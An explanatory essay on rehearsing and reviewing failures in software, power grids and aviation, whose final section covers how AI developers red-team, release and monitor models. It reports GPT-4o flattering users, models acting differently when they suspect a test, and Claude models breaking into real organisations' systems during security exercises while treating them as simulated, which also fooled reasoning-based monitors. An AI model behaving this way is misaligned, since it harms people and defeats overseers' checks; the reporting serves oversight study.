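Internet companies can rehearse failures more freely. In 2011 Netflix described Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the consequences. The shutdowns show whether losing one server can harm customers, and they give teams a constant reason to build services that can survive the loss. Netflix later added exercises that move all traffic out of a region.

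This practice, which engineers call *fault injection*, was tested in September 2015, when Amazon's database service failed in one region. Netflix reported only a brief dip in service there and credited its regional exercises, which had prepared it to move customers elsewhere. A single case is weak evidence that the exercises helped. Netflix also had more spare capacity than many of Amazon's other customers and had designed its service to run in several regions.

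*Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan et al., 2018) describes a Facebook system that moves traffic out of a failing data centre in a safe order. Engineers test it regularly by moving traffic out of working ones. Over more than four years, Facebook used the system to handle over 100 data-centre outages. The drills and the real emergencies used the same procedures, which makes it more plausible that practice helped, but the paper does not compare Facebook with a company that had the tools and skipped the drills.

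Facebook's 2021 outage also shows the limits of rehearsal. Its engineers had practised losing services, data centres and whole regions, and Janardhan credited those drills with making the restart smoother. But they had never practised losing the backbone, so no drill had revealed that losing it would also leave them without their tools.

Some drills reveal problems that have little to do with software. During one of Google's annual disaster exercises, a data centre on backup power needed more diesel, and staff did not know who could approve the emergency purchase. Krishnan (2012), who ran the programme, recalled in *Weathering the Unexpected* that someone offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

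Deliberately introducing faults to test a system can cause a real failure. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency diesel generators started. The operators had disabled several safety systems and continued after the reactor had drifted far from the planned conditions. To reduce the risk, engineers who inject faults usually begin with a few machines, decide beforehand which readings will end the test, and make sure they can stop it at once.

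## Incident reviews and whether they prevent repeats

Drills rehearse failures that engineers have already imagined, and engineers often learn something new from real ones. After a serious failure, most operators hold an *incident review*, a written inquiry that reconstructs events, identifies what contributed and recommends changes. Software engineers often call it a postmortem. Reviews take a lot of skilled people's time, and it is hard to tell how well they work because their main benefit is that future failures don't happen.

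### From evidence to repairs

Evidence disappears quickly after an incident because computers overwrite old logs, engineers restart the machines that failed, and people's memories change as they hear other accounts. The review leader therefore starts by copying logs, measurements and chat messages, and by interviewing the people who responded. The leader uses these to build a timeline of what the machines did and what people saw and believed at each point. The reviewers then ask which conditions allowed the failure to start, spread or last, and what changes would remove them. Each change needs an owner, a deadline and someone to check that it is finished.

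SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes how internet companies usually review incidents. One or two experienced people prepare the material. A few days or weeks after the incident, five to more than 50 people meet for about an hour, go through the timeline and add what they know. The pressure to leave with a list of repairs can cut the analysis short, so one company holds two meetings about ten days apart, the first to work out what happened and the second to decide what to do about it.

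Many of the repairs listed in incident reviews are never made. J. Paul Reed, writing in ACM Queue, describes how a repair that seemed critical in the review meeting loses out to a promised feature or the next incident. In an industry survey Reed cites, 91% of respondents considered recording repairs the core purpose of a review.

Reed also spent three months observing 12 engineers at a company that cared more about understanding its systems. In one case, the security team had disabled some options in shared networking code, and another team's next release caused an outage. The review showed that the security team had no record of which versions of the code were in use. The security team then began tracking versions and offering help to teams with old ones. Teams at this company could also skip a repair if they thought a few short outages would cost less than preventing them.

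### Blame and hindsight

The people who know most about a failure are often the ones who made mistakes during it, and they will say less if they expect punishment. Many companies therefore promise *blameless* reviews, which the engineer John Allspaw popularised in 2012 while at the online marketplace Etsy. SNAFUcatchers point out that most of these reviews remove punishment but not blame, because people still attribute the outcome to someone's action. Even freedom from punishment is harder to maintain after an expensive failure, when senior managers take more interest and some reviews turn into "stage plays" with prepared statements and topics that everyone avoids.

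Reviewers who want to be fair must also contend with *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as more predictable than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Those who were not told the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won judged that it had been 57% likely. In a further experiment, asking people to ignore what they knew about the outcome made little difference.

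Professionals have a similar problem when they judge one another's work. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 medical cases. They prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the patient suffered temporary harm in one and permanent harm in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent.

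Reviewers can partly correct for this by asking what a decision looked like at the time. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 seem careless to anyone who knows that a blackout followed, but because their alarms were silent, they had some reason to think the trouble was elsewhere. O'Reilly's *Broken Incentives and Initiatives* warns that "why did you do that?" can sound like an accusation, and suggests asking about the person's thought process. When an expert has misread a fault, Surfing Complexity's *How incidents can teach us about what’s already working well* recommends asking how the expert reached that conclusion. The expert's reasoning is usually right, so colleagues can learn from it even when it fails.

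### Pooling what each person knows

The STELLA report suggests why reviews might help with systems that nobody fully understands. It came out of a workshop in New York in March 2017, held during a winter storm called Stella. About 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University attended. They started from what they called Woods' theorem, which says that as a system grows more complex, any one person's picture of it rapidly becomes less accurate. Engineers cannot see running software directly, so they infer what it is doing from their screens. Each engineer's picture is incomplete and out of date in different places. An incident reveals an important error in these pictures, and a review lets people correct it together.

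An engineer at one company at the workshop changed some installation instructions to set up a single test server, without realising that several hundred other servers used them too. Those servers began replacing their web software with a version that would not start. The site stayed up because the automatic updater was broken on a few machines, which kept running the old version. To explain this, the reviewers had to combine knowledge of the software store, the update tool and the individual servers.

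At another company, even simple commands on the main server took minutes. A tool that recorded every command the engineers typed was waiting each time for a log-collection program that had stalled. The company had installed the tool for audits and to provide timelines for incident reviews, but it made this incident worse.

Everyone at the workshop agreed that reviews had improved their systems. But they all worked for companies that already believed in reviews, they chose their own cases, and they had no comparison with companies that didn't hold reviews. They also admitted that few people read old reviews, and one called the collection a "write-only memory". If so, most of the benefit goes to the people who took part in the review and is lost when they leave.

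### Panels and independent investigators

A company can examine its own records, but it cannot alone investigate a failure that involved dozens of others, so European law requires an expert panel after a major blackout. The panel's chairs must come from grid operators that the incident did not directly affect, according to ENTSO-E (2025). The panel on the 2025 Iberian blackout first met two weeks after the event, with an Austrian and a Hungarian as chairs. Its 49 members included experts from grid operators and regulators across Europe. Spain and Portugal also had members on it because their staff knew the grids involved.

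The panel published a factual report in October 2025, covering the state of the grid, the sequence of events and the restoration. It analysed causes and made recommendations only in its final report of March 2026, after 16 meetings (ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026)). Publishing the facts first lets everyone challenge them before the panel commits to an explanation. Neither report assigned liability, which the panel left to national authorities.

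Avoiding the question of liability did not persuade every company to cooperate. Klaus Kaschnitz, the panel's Austrian co-chair, said some companies refused to share their data and other data did not exist (Lusa, 2025). The panel was also only partly independent, since some members worked for the operators and regulators whose rules it had to assess. It still criticised those rules, which suggests that its mixed membership kept any one member from controlling the result.

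The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is more independent of the industries it investigates. It is separate from the airlines and from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, and it can compel companies to provide evidence. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers to help establish the facts, but its own staff do the analysis. The NTSB publishes its evidence along with its findings, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

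The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to act on its recommendations. In July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island because fuel vapour ignited in a tank. Within five months the NTSB recommended making such vapour less flammable. The Federal Aviation Administration did not require this until 2008.

### The dispute over root causes

The NTSB usually ends an investigation by stating a "probable cause". In ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel said there was "not a single root cause", though it arranged its findings in a "root cause tree" with several branches. Investigators disagree about how much this difference matters.

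Cook opposed naming a single cause for a failure. In a commentary on Cook, Allspaw added that naming one gives false reassurance, because people fix that cause and assume the failure cannot return. At the time, Allspaw still saw some value in the "five whys", a method in which investigators keep asking why until they reach an underlying cause, but he later added a note saying he no longer did.

The 2024 CrowdStrike failure shows how a review's recommendations depend on where the investigator stops. An investigator who stopped at the mismatch between the new rule and the program would recommend correcting the number of values. One who asked why the crash hit millions of computers at once would find that the company sent out rules without a staged release. Both findings are true, but fixing the second also protects against many other faults.

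Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that treats safety as a matter of control and does not depend on choosing the right chain of questions. Investigators draw the system as a hierarchy, from equipment up through operators and managers to regulators and lawmakers. Each level should place limits on the one below and receive reports back. At every level, investigators ask which limit was missing or ineffective, what the people there believed, and why their decisions made sense to them.

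In the Iberian case, the missing limit was on voltage. Leveson's method would lead investigators from the plants that disconnected to the grid operator, which lacked fast controls, and then to the regulators, whose rules set no penalty for plants that controlled voltage poorly. The method makes investigators less likely to stop at the last person who touched the equipment. It also takes longer and can produce dozens of findings without showing which to address first.

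Defenders of root causes reply that naming a cause gets things fixed. A manager can pay for one specific repair more easily than for changes to a dozen interacting conditions, and engineers can test whether it worked. Linux developers similarly use bisection to find the change that exposed a fault, then undo it. O'Reilly's view that isolating a single cause has little or no value is therefore too strong. Knowing the trigger is often enough to restore service, but it helps little in preventing the next failure, which may have a different trigger and still depend on many of the same conditions.

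People's jobs may influence which side they take. At the company Reed studied, developers used the term "root cause" twice as often as security engineers, who used it twice as often as operations engineers. Developers can often point to a faulty piece of code, while operations staff spend more time on how the pieces interact.

### Debriefing experiments and aviation

The best experimental evidence concerns much smaller reviews. Teams in the armed forces and in hospitals often hold a *debrief*, a short discussion of how a task or exercise went. In 2013 Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, covering 2,136 people or teams, and found that debriefing raised performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations (*d* = 0.67). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person or team that held debriefs did better than about 75% of those that did not. They describe this as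 an improvement of about 25%, which appears to be the rise from the 50th percentile to the 75th and does not mean 25% fewer mistakes.

Leaving out three unusually large results reduced the effect to 0.54. Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefing at random, so the teams that held debriefs may sometimes have been better already. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, but the six from real work showed a similar effect of 0.56. The debriefs lasted 18 minutes on average, and the studies mostly measured how well people then did a similar task. The studies are good evidence that talking over recent work helps people do it better, but they did not test whether a review prevents a rare failure a year later in another department.

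Aviation comes closer to answering this, because investigators have examined nearly every serious airline accident for decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a rate about 39 times lower. Reviews don't account for all of the improvement, since engines, weather forecasts, radar and flight simulators also got better over the same period. But some of those advances came out of accident investigations, so it is hard to isolate the effect of reviews.

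Individual cases show how reviews can help. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system for reporting such near-misses, and the Federal Aviation Administration agreed to waive most penalties for people who reported their own unintentional violations. Airlines also fly thousands of similar aircraft under similar rules, so a lesson from one flight applies to many others, while a company with a unique computer system gets less from each review.

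### Texas, 2011 to 2026

In February 2011, freezing weather shut down power plants in Texas and elsewhere in the south-west, and about 1.3 million customers had no electricity at the worst point, according to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011). In a six-month inquiry, NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, easily identified the cause and recommended better protection against the cold.

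The advice was not new even then. The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) devoted a chapter to earlier cold spells. Some of the equipment that froze in 2011 had also failed in earlier freezes, including one in December 1989 that led to the state grid operator's first system-wide rolling blackouts. BNN Bloomberg (2021) quotes the report's finding that many generators had failed to "institutionalize knowledge" from past winters.

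Most of the 2011 recommendations became voluntary guidelines. According to Governing, FERC's chairman Richard Glick later said that few generators or gas producers followed them. Plant owners had little incentive to do so, because they would have had to pay for insulation and heaters immediately to prevent losses that might be ten years off and would fall mostly on their customers. Cold weather threatened the grid again in 2014 and 2018, and investigators repeated the advice after the 2018 event.

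In February 2021 a longer and colder storm, known as Uri, hit Texas. For more than two days an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, nearly half the highest winter demand recorded there. ERCOT, the company that operates the grid, disconnected up to 20,000 MW of customer demand to save the rest of the system. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 died, many from hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the state at $80 billion to $130 billion.

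NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* attributes 44% of the plant failures across Texas and neighbouring states to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, mainly shortages of natural gas. In Texas, 26 generating units still had no winter plan. Across the region, 81% of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures within the plants' stated design limits. Many owners were therefore wrong about what their equipment could withstand, which suggests that a written plan would not have been enough without inspections.

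Glick said the 2011 recommendations "were not acted on" and promised that the new ones would not "gather dust on the shelf" (FERC, 2021). This time, binding rules followed. Texas passed a law requiring winter protection for power plants, transmission equipment and gas facilities (ERCOT, *Weatherization*, 2025). The inquiries into Uri and Elliott, a December 2022 storm, also contributed to federal standards (FERC, *2025 Long Term Reliability Assessment Presentation*, 2026).

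ERCOT had carried out 4,588 inspections by the end of the 2025–26 winter. In 2022–23 its inspectors gave 75 sites extra time to correct shortcomings, and three winters later none needed it. *2026 Summer Weatherization Workshop* (Kezell, 2026) compares Winter Storm Uri with the six main winter storms since. The figures cover only plants that can run on demand, so they leave out wind and solar.

| Storm | ERCOT's severity score | Capacity out of service at the worst point |
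|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 2,887 | 33.1% |
| Landon, February 2022 | 324 | 12.6% |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| Heather, January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Enzo, January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| Kingston, February 2025 | 467 | 7.7% |
| Fern, January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

The most useful comparison is between Elliott and Fern, which were about equally severe. The share of capacity out of service in Fern was less than half that in Elliott. Heather was harsher than Elliott but also did less damage. Both results are consistent with the rules and inspections working, but ERCOT is judging its own programme and has only seven storms to compare.

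Other factors also helped. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports no grid emergency or system-wide outage, and mentions larger reserves, better use of batteries, and backup fuel at some plants. Cloud cover and closed schools also kept demand below the forecast. Most of these factors help explain why customers kept their power, but only backup fuel would clearly have kept more plants running. No storm since Uri has had even half its severity score, so the rules remain untested against a storm like it.

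The national picture is similar. In September 2026 a joint review by FERC and NERC credited the grid's good performance that winter partly to earlier storm reports and binding standards, according to FERC. The two bodies had written those reports, so they were partly assessing their own work. Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, still warned that the storms had brought the system "close to the edge".

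The main recommendation was much the same in 2011 and 2021. The 2011 advice was sound, but the review gave no one a duty to carry it out. After 2021, inspectors could visit a plant and the state could fine its owner up to $1 million a day.

### Measuring repairs and publishing failures

Companies often judge their progress by the average time they take to repair a failure. This average is unreliable because a few long outages dominate it. Suppose a company has 20 incidents every quarter, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of lasting 20 hours and otherwise lasts 30 minutes. In a quarter with one long outage, the average is 88.5 minutes. In a quarter with none, which happens 36% of the time by luck, it is 30 minutes. A manager comparing the two quarters could wrongly conclude that the latest reviews had cut repair times by two-thirds.

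Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by running simulations with real companies' incident data. Operators would learn more by checking whether they finished the repairs they promised and whether the same conditions contributed to later failures. In Texas, promised repairs had gone unfinished and the same conditions had contributed to later failures well before 2021.

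Outsiders usually cannot check whether a company's incident reviews prevent repeats, because most companies keep their reviews private and each chooses what to publish. SNAFUcatchers describe public reports as "pale and stale" compared with what the engineers involved know. Even a detailed report like Cloudflare's is the company's own account. Published reviews are therefore a poor basis for judging whether one company learns faster than another.

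The US Cyber Safety Review Board tried to fill this gap. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, partly on the model of the NTSB, to review major security breaches. In 2024 it reported on hackers linked to China who had used a stolen digital key to break into US officials' Microsoft email accounts. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, then found that it had no evidence for it. It corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

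In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, leaving the board's investigation of Chinese intrusions into US phone companies unfinished. The board was created by presidential order and had no power to compel evidence. Congress established the NTSB by law, so an administration would find it harder to stop an NTSB investigation.

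## How AI companies release, monitor and review their models

AI developers test opaque models, release them in steps, watch how people use them and investigate when something goes wrong. Engineers at Google and Cloudflare follow a similar routine for their software. But a faulty model often gives a fluent answer that is wrong or harmful, instead of crashing or returning an error as a faulty program usually does. This makes its failures harder to measure, and the companies have documented several that their measurements missed.

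### Tests before release and tiers of access

Anthropic had outside organisations *red-team* Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, or try to make them misbehave, before it launched the models in June 2026. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours on this, according to company statements reported by Quartz. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round a model's safeguards on almost any request.

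Even a well-tested model may be too dangerous to give to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it was so much more capable than previous ones. Instead, a limited set of partners used it for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic said in the model's *system card*, the developer's report on a model's tests and risks, that it would use the findings to decide how to release later models.

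Fable 5 was the first model of this class that Anthropic offered to everyone. Its successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields have to apply for it. OpenAI similarly limited its Astra model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

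Tiered access and staged release both limit who can use a model, but for different purposes. The first group in a staged release, called the canary, should resemble the rest of the users, whereas Anthropic chooses Mythos users because they are less likely than the public to misuse the model. Security researchers could use a model for months without discovering how it responds to someone in a mental health crisis.

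Separate safeguards are convenient because a company can change them without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions that the company did this when it updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. However, both versions share any flaw in the model itself, and Fable's extra safeguards cover only some subjects.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic has not said clearly enough which test results would cross its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In one test, specialists used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know what number would have crossed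 it. He also disputes a separate decision that the model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research.

Developers also have growing reason to doubt the tests. In one audit, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test in a way that affected its choices in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic figures, quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

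### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this account on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others want the companies to stop training new ones.

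Anthropic already uses some models only internally. In August 2026 it described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. The company had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Keeping a model internal reduces some risks, because criminals cannot use it unless they steal it and the company can monitor everyone who uses it. But employees may give the model access to the company's code and computers, where a harmful action could do far more damage than in an ordinary chat. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended. For misalignment that is already known or appears only in particular situations, the company judged catastrophic harm from external use to be unlikely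 compared with harm from internal use.

An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of its models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But several employees at frontier companies feared that executives would put profit first.

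The events of 2026 support Anthropic's reply. According to Mills, unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's own models also entered outside systems during tests before release. A model used only internally also has fewer and more similar users, who will find fewer of its faults. If a company trains later models on an internal model's output, a flaw in that output could still reach the public.

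### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery to the last stage of training. In that stage, the model writes responses, the training system scores them using several signals, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes to improve memory and use more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that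 together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

The update generally did well on sets of prepared questions, including those about behaviour. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups, and they seemed to like it. But some of the experts who tried the model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers had to weigh the good test results against a few people's impressions, and they decided to launch.

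OpenAI's A/B test served as a canary release, but it measured the wrong thing. The company looked for problems using approval ratings, which flattery tends to raise. A larger test group would only have made the company more confident in a bad update.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback restored the old behaviour but could not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

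Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model's sycophancy clearly contradicted the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave and has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had written down the right goal but had not tested whether the update met it.

OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception, poor reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also began to add sycophancy tests to its release process, planned early trials with volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the company's first statement "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good outage postmortem. But OpenAI made these commitments a week after the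 failure, so they do not show whether testers' doubts have since stopped a launch.

### Three faults that made Claude's answers worse

A model can also give worse answers when nobody has changed it, because the systems that run it are faulty. Anthropic had three such faults at once in August and early September 2025, and described them in unusual detail in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong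 servers. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious mistakes into code. They rolled it back on 2 September.

The remaining fault was a latent defect. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, and then choosing among the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes went missing because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate defect in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens.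 The shortcut then sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain combinations of model settings and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its engineers normally run benchmarks and release changes to small canary groups first, but these checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and may still give the right final answer. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

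A benchmark can easily miss such a fault. As a rough example, suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and a routing error sends 0.8% of questions to servers where half of the answers that would have been correct come out wrong. The score falls by about a third of a percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone commonly moves the score by more than one point. Engineers would need roughly 250,000 questions for each version to detect the fall reliably. If the error affected 16% of questions, the score would fall by more than six points, which 1,000 questions would usually reveal.

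This was a gray failure, which users could see but the company's monitoring did not detect. An alarm that counts failed requests probably would not have gone off, because a request that gets a bad answer still counts as completed. Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added a test for unexpected characters, and planned to run quality checks continuously on the live service. It declared the incident over on 17 September, according to its *Model output quality* (2025).

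### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had found the cases by reviewing records of its own tests, and in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) it encouraged other developers to do the same.

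Anthropic's longer review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September and added a fourth case. In each case, a model was working on a security exercise against a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but the exercise was misconfigured and the connection was open. The same outside partner had built all four exercises, so its mistakes affected four different models. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to public versions, as is usual in such tests.

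Anthropic first looked for the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering transcripts for an upcoming investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

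Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven test runs, and nothing else as serious. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 50 years to finish. Anthropic probably had to use a model for the review, but a model may share blind spots with the models it is checking.

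In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. By then, staff had restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changed the evidence in front of them. Clearer signs that the systems were real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Being able to run such tests is an advantage of investigating software, since an air accident investigator cannot rerun a pilot's decision with one instrument changed.

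The company concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, had goals beyond the exercise, or had tried to hide what they had done. It had seen milder forms of both faults before, but its tests before release had not shown how severe they could be. None of those tests had combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was simulated or real with a task that had no permitted solution.

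Anthropic looked in training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models' rate is still high, and the company cautioned that results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

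Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Newly built monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the systems as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. A monitor that relies on a model's own account can therefore fail when the model does. Anthropic believes that correct isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, but argues that a model should behave acceptably even when such barriers fail.

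All these findings come from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company had checked them before publication. Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR would have access to other transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information.

That was much more access than METR had for its review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews.

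Outsiders have also examined OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in one of its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That case did not depend on a company's willingness to search its own records, but METR's investigations require a company's consent, and a company that expected an embarrassing result could refuse.

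### What the law requires companies to report

Governments have begun to require reports of the most serious failures. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for doing so.

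| Law | Deadline for a first report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

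For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum penalty is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU's shortest deadline for reporting an incident is two days, and it applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

How a law defines an incident matters at least as much as its reporting deadlines. California's "critical safety incident" covers death or injury that results from losing control of a model, or from someone tampering with or stealing its weights (the numbers it learned in training). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

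Anthropic's four incidents probably fell outside this definition, since the company reported no injuries and found no attempt at concealment. The GPT-4o update and the faults of August 2025 would not have qualified either. The EU's broader definition includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a break-in that did enough damage could count.

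Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could reveal that a company has neglected its own procedures, but the auditors might arrive many months after a failure, when some of the evidence is gone.

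None of these laws sets up an independent investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board. California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes anonymised summaries. The EU comes closest, because the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. But the Commission also enforces the rules, so if a failure exposed a weakness in its supervision, it would have to judge its own work.

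### What incident databases can show

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with public lists of AI failures. Volunteers and editors have built the AI Incident Database since 2020, mostly from news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. These lists can show that a kind of harm has happened, that it has happened more than once, and which products were involved. Developers can use them to choose what to test.

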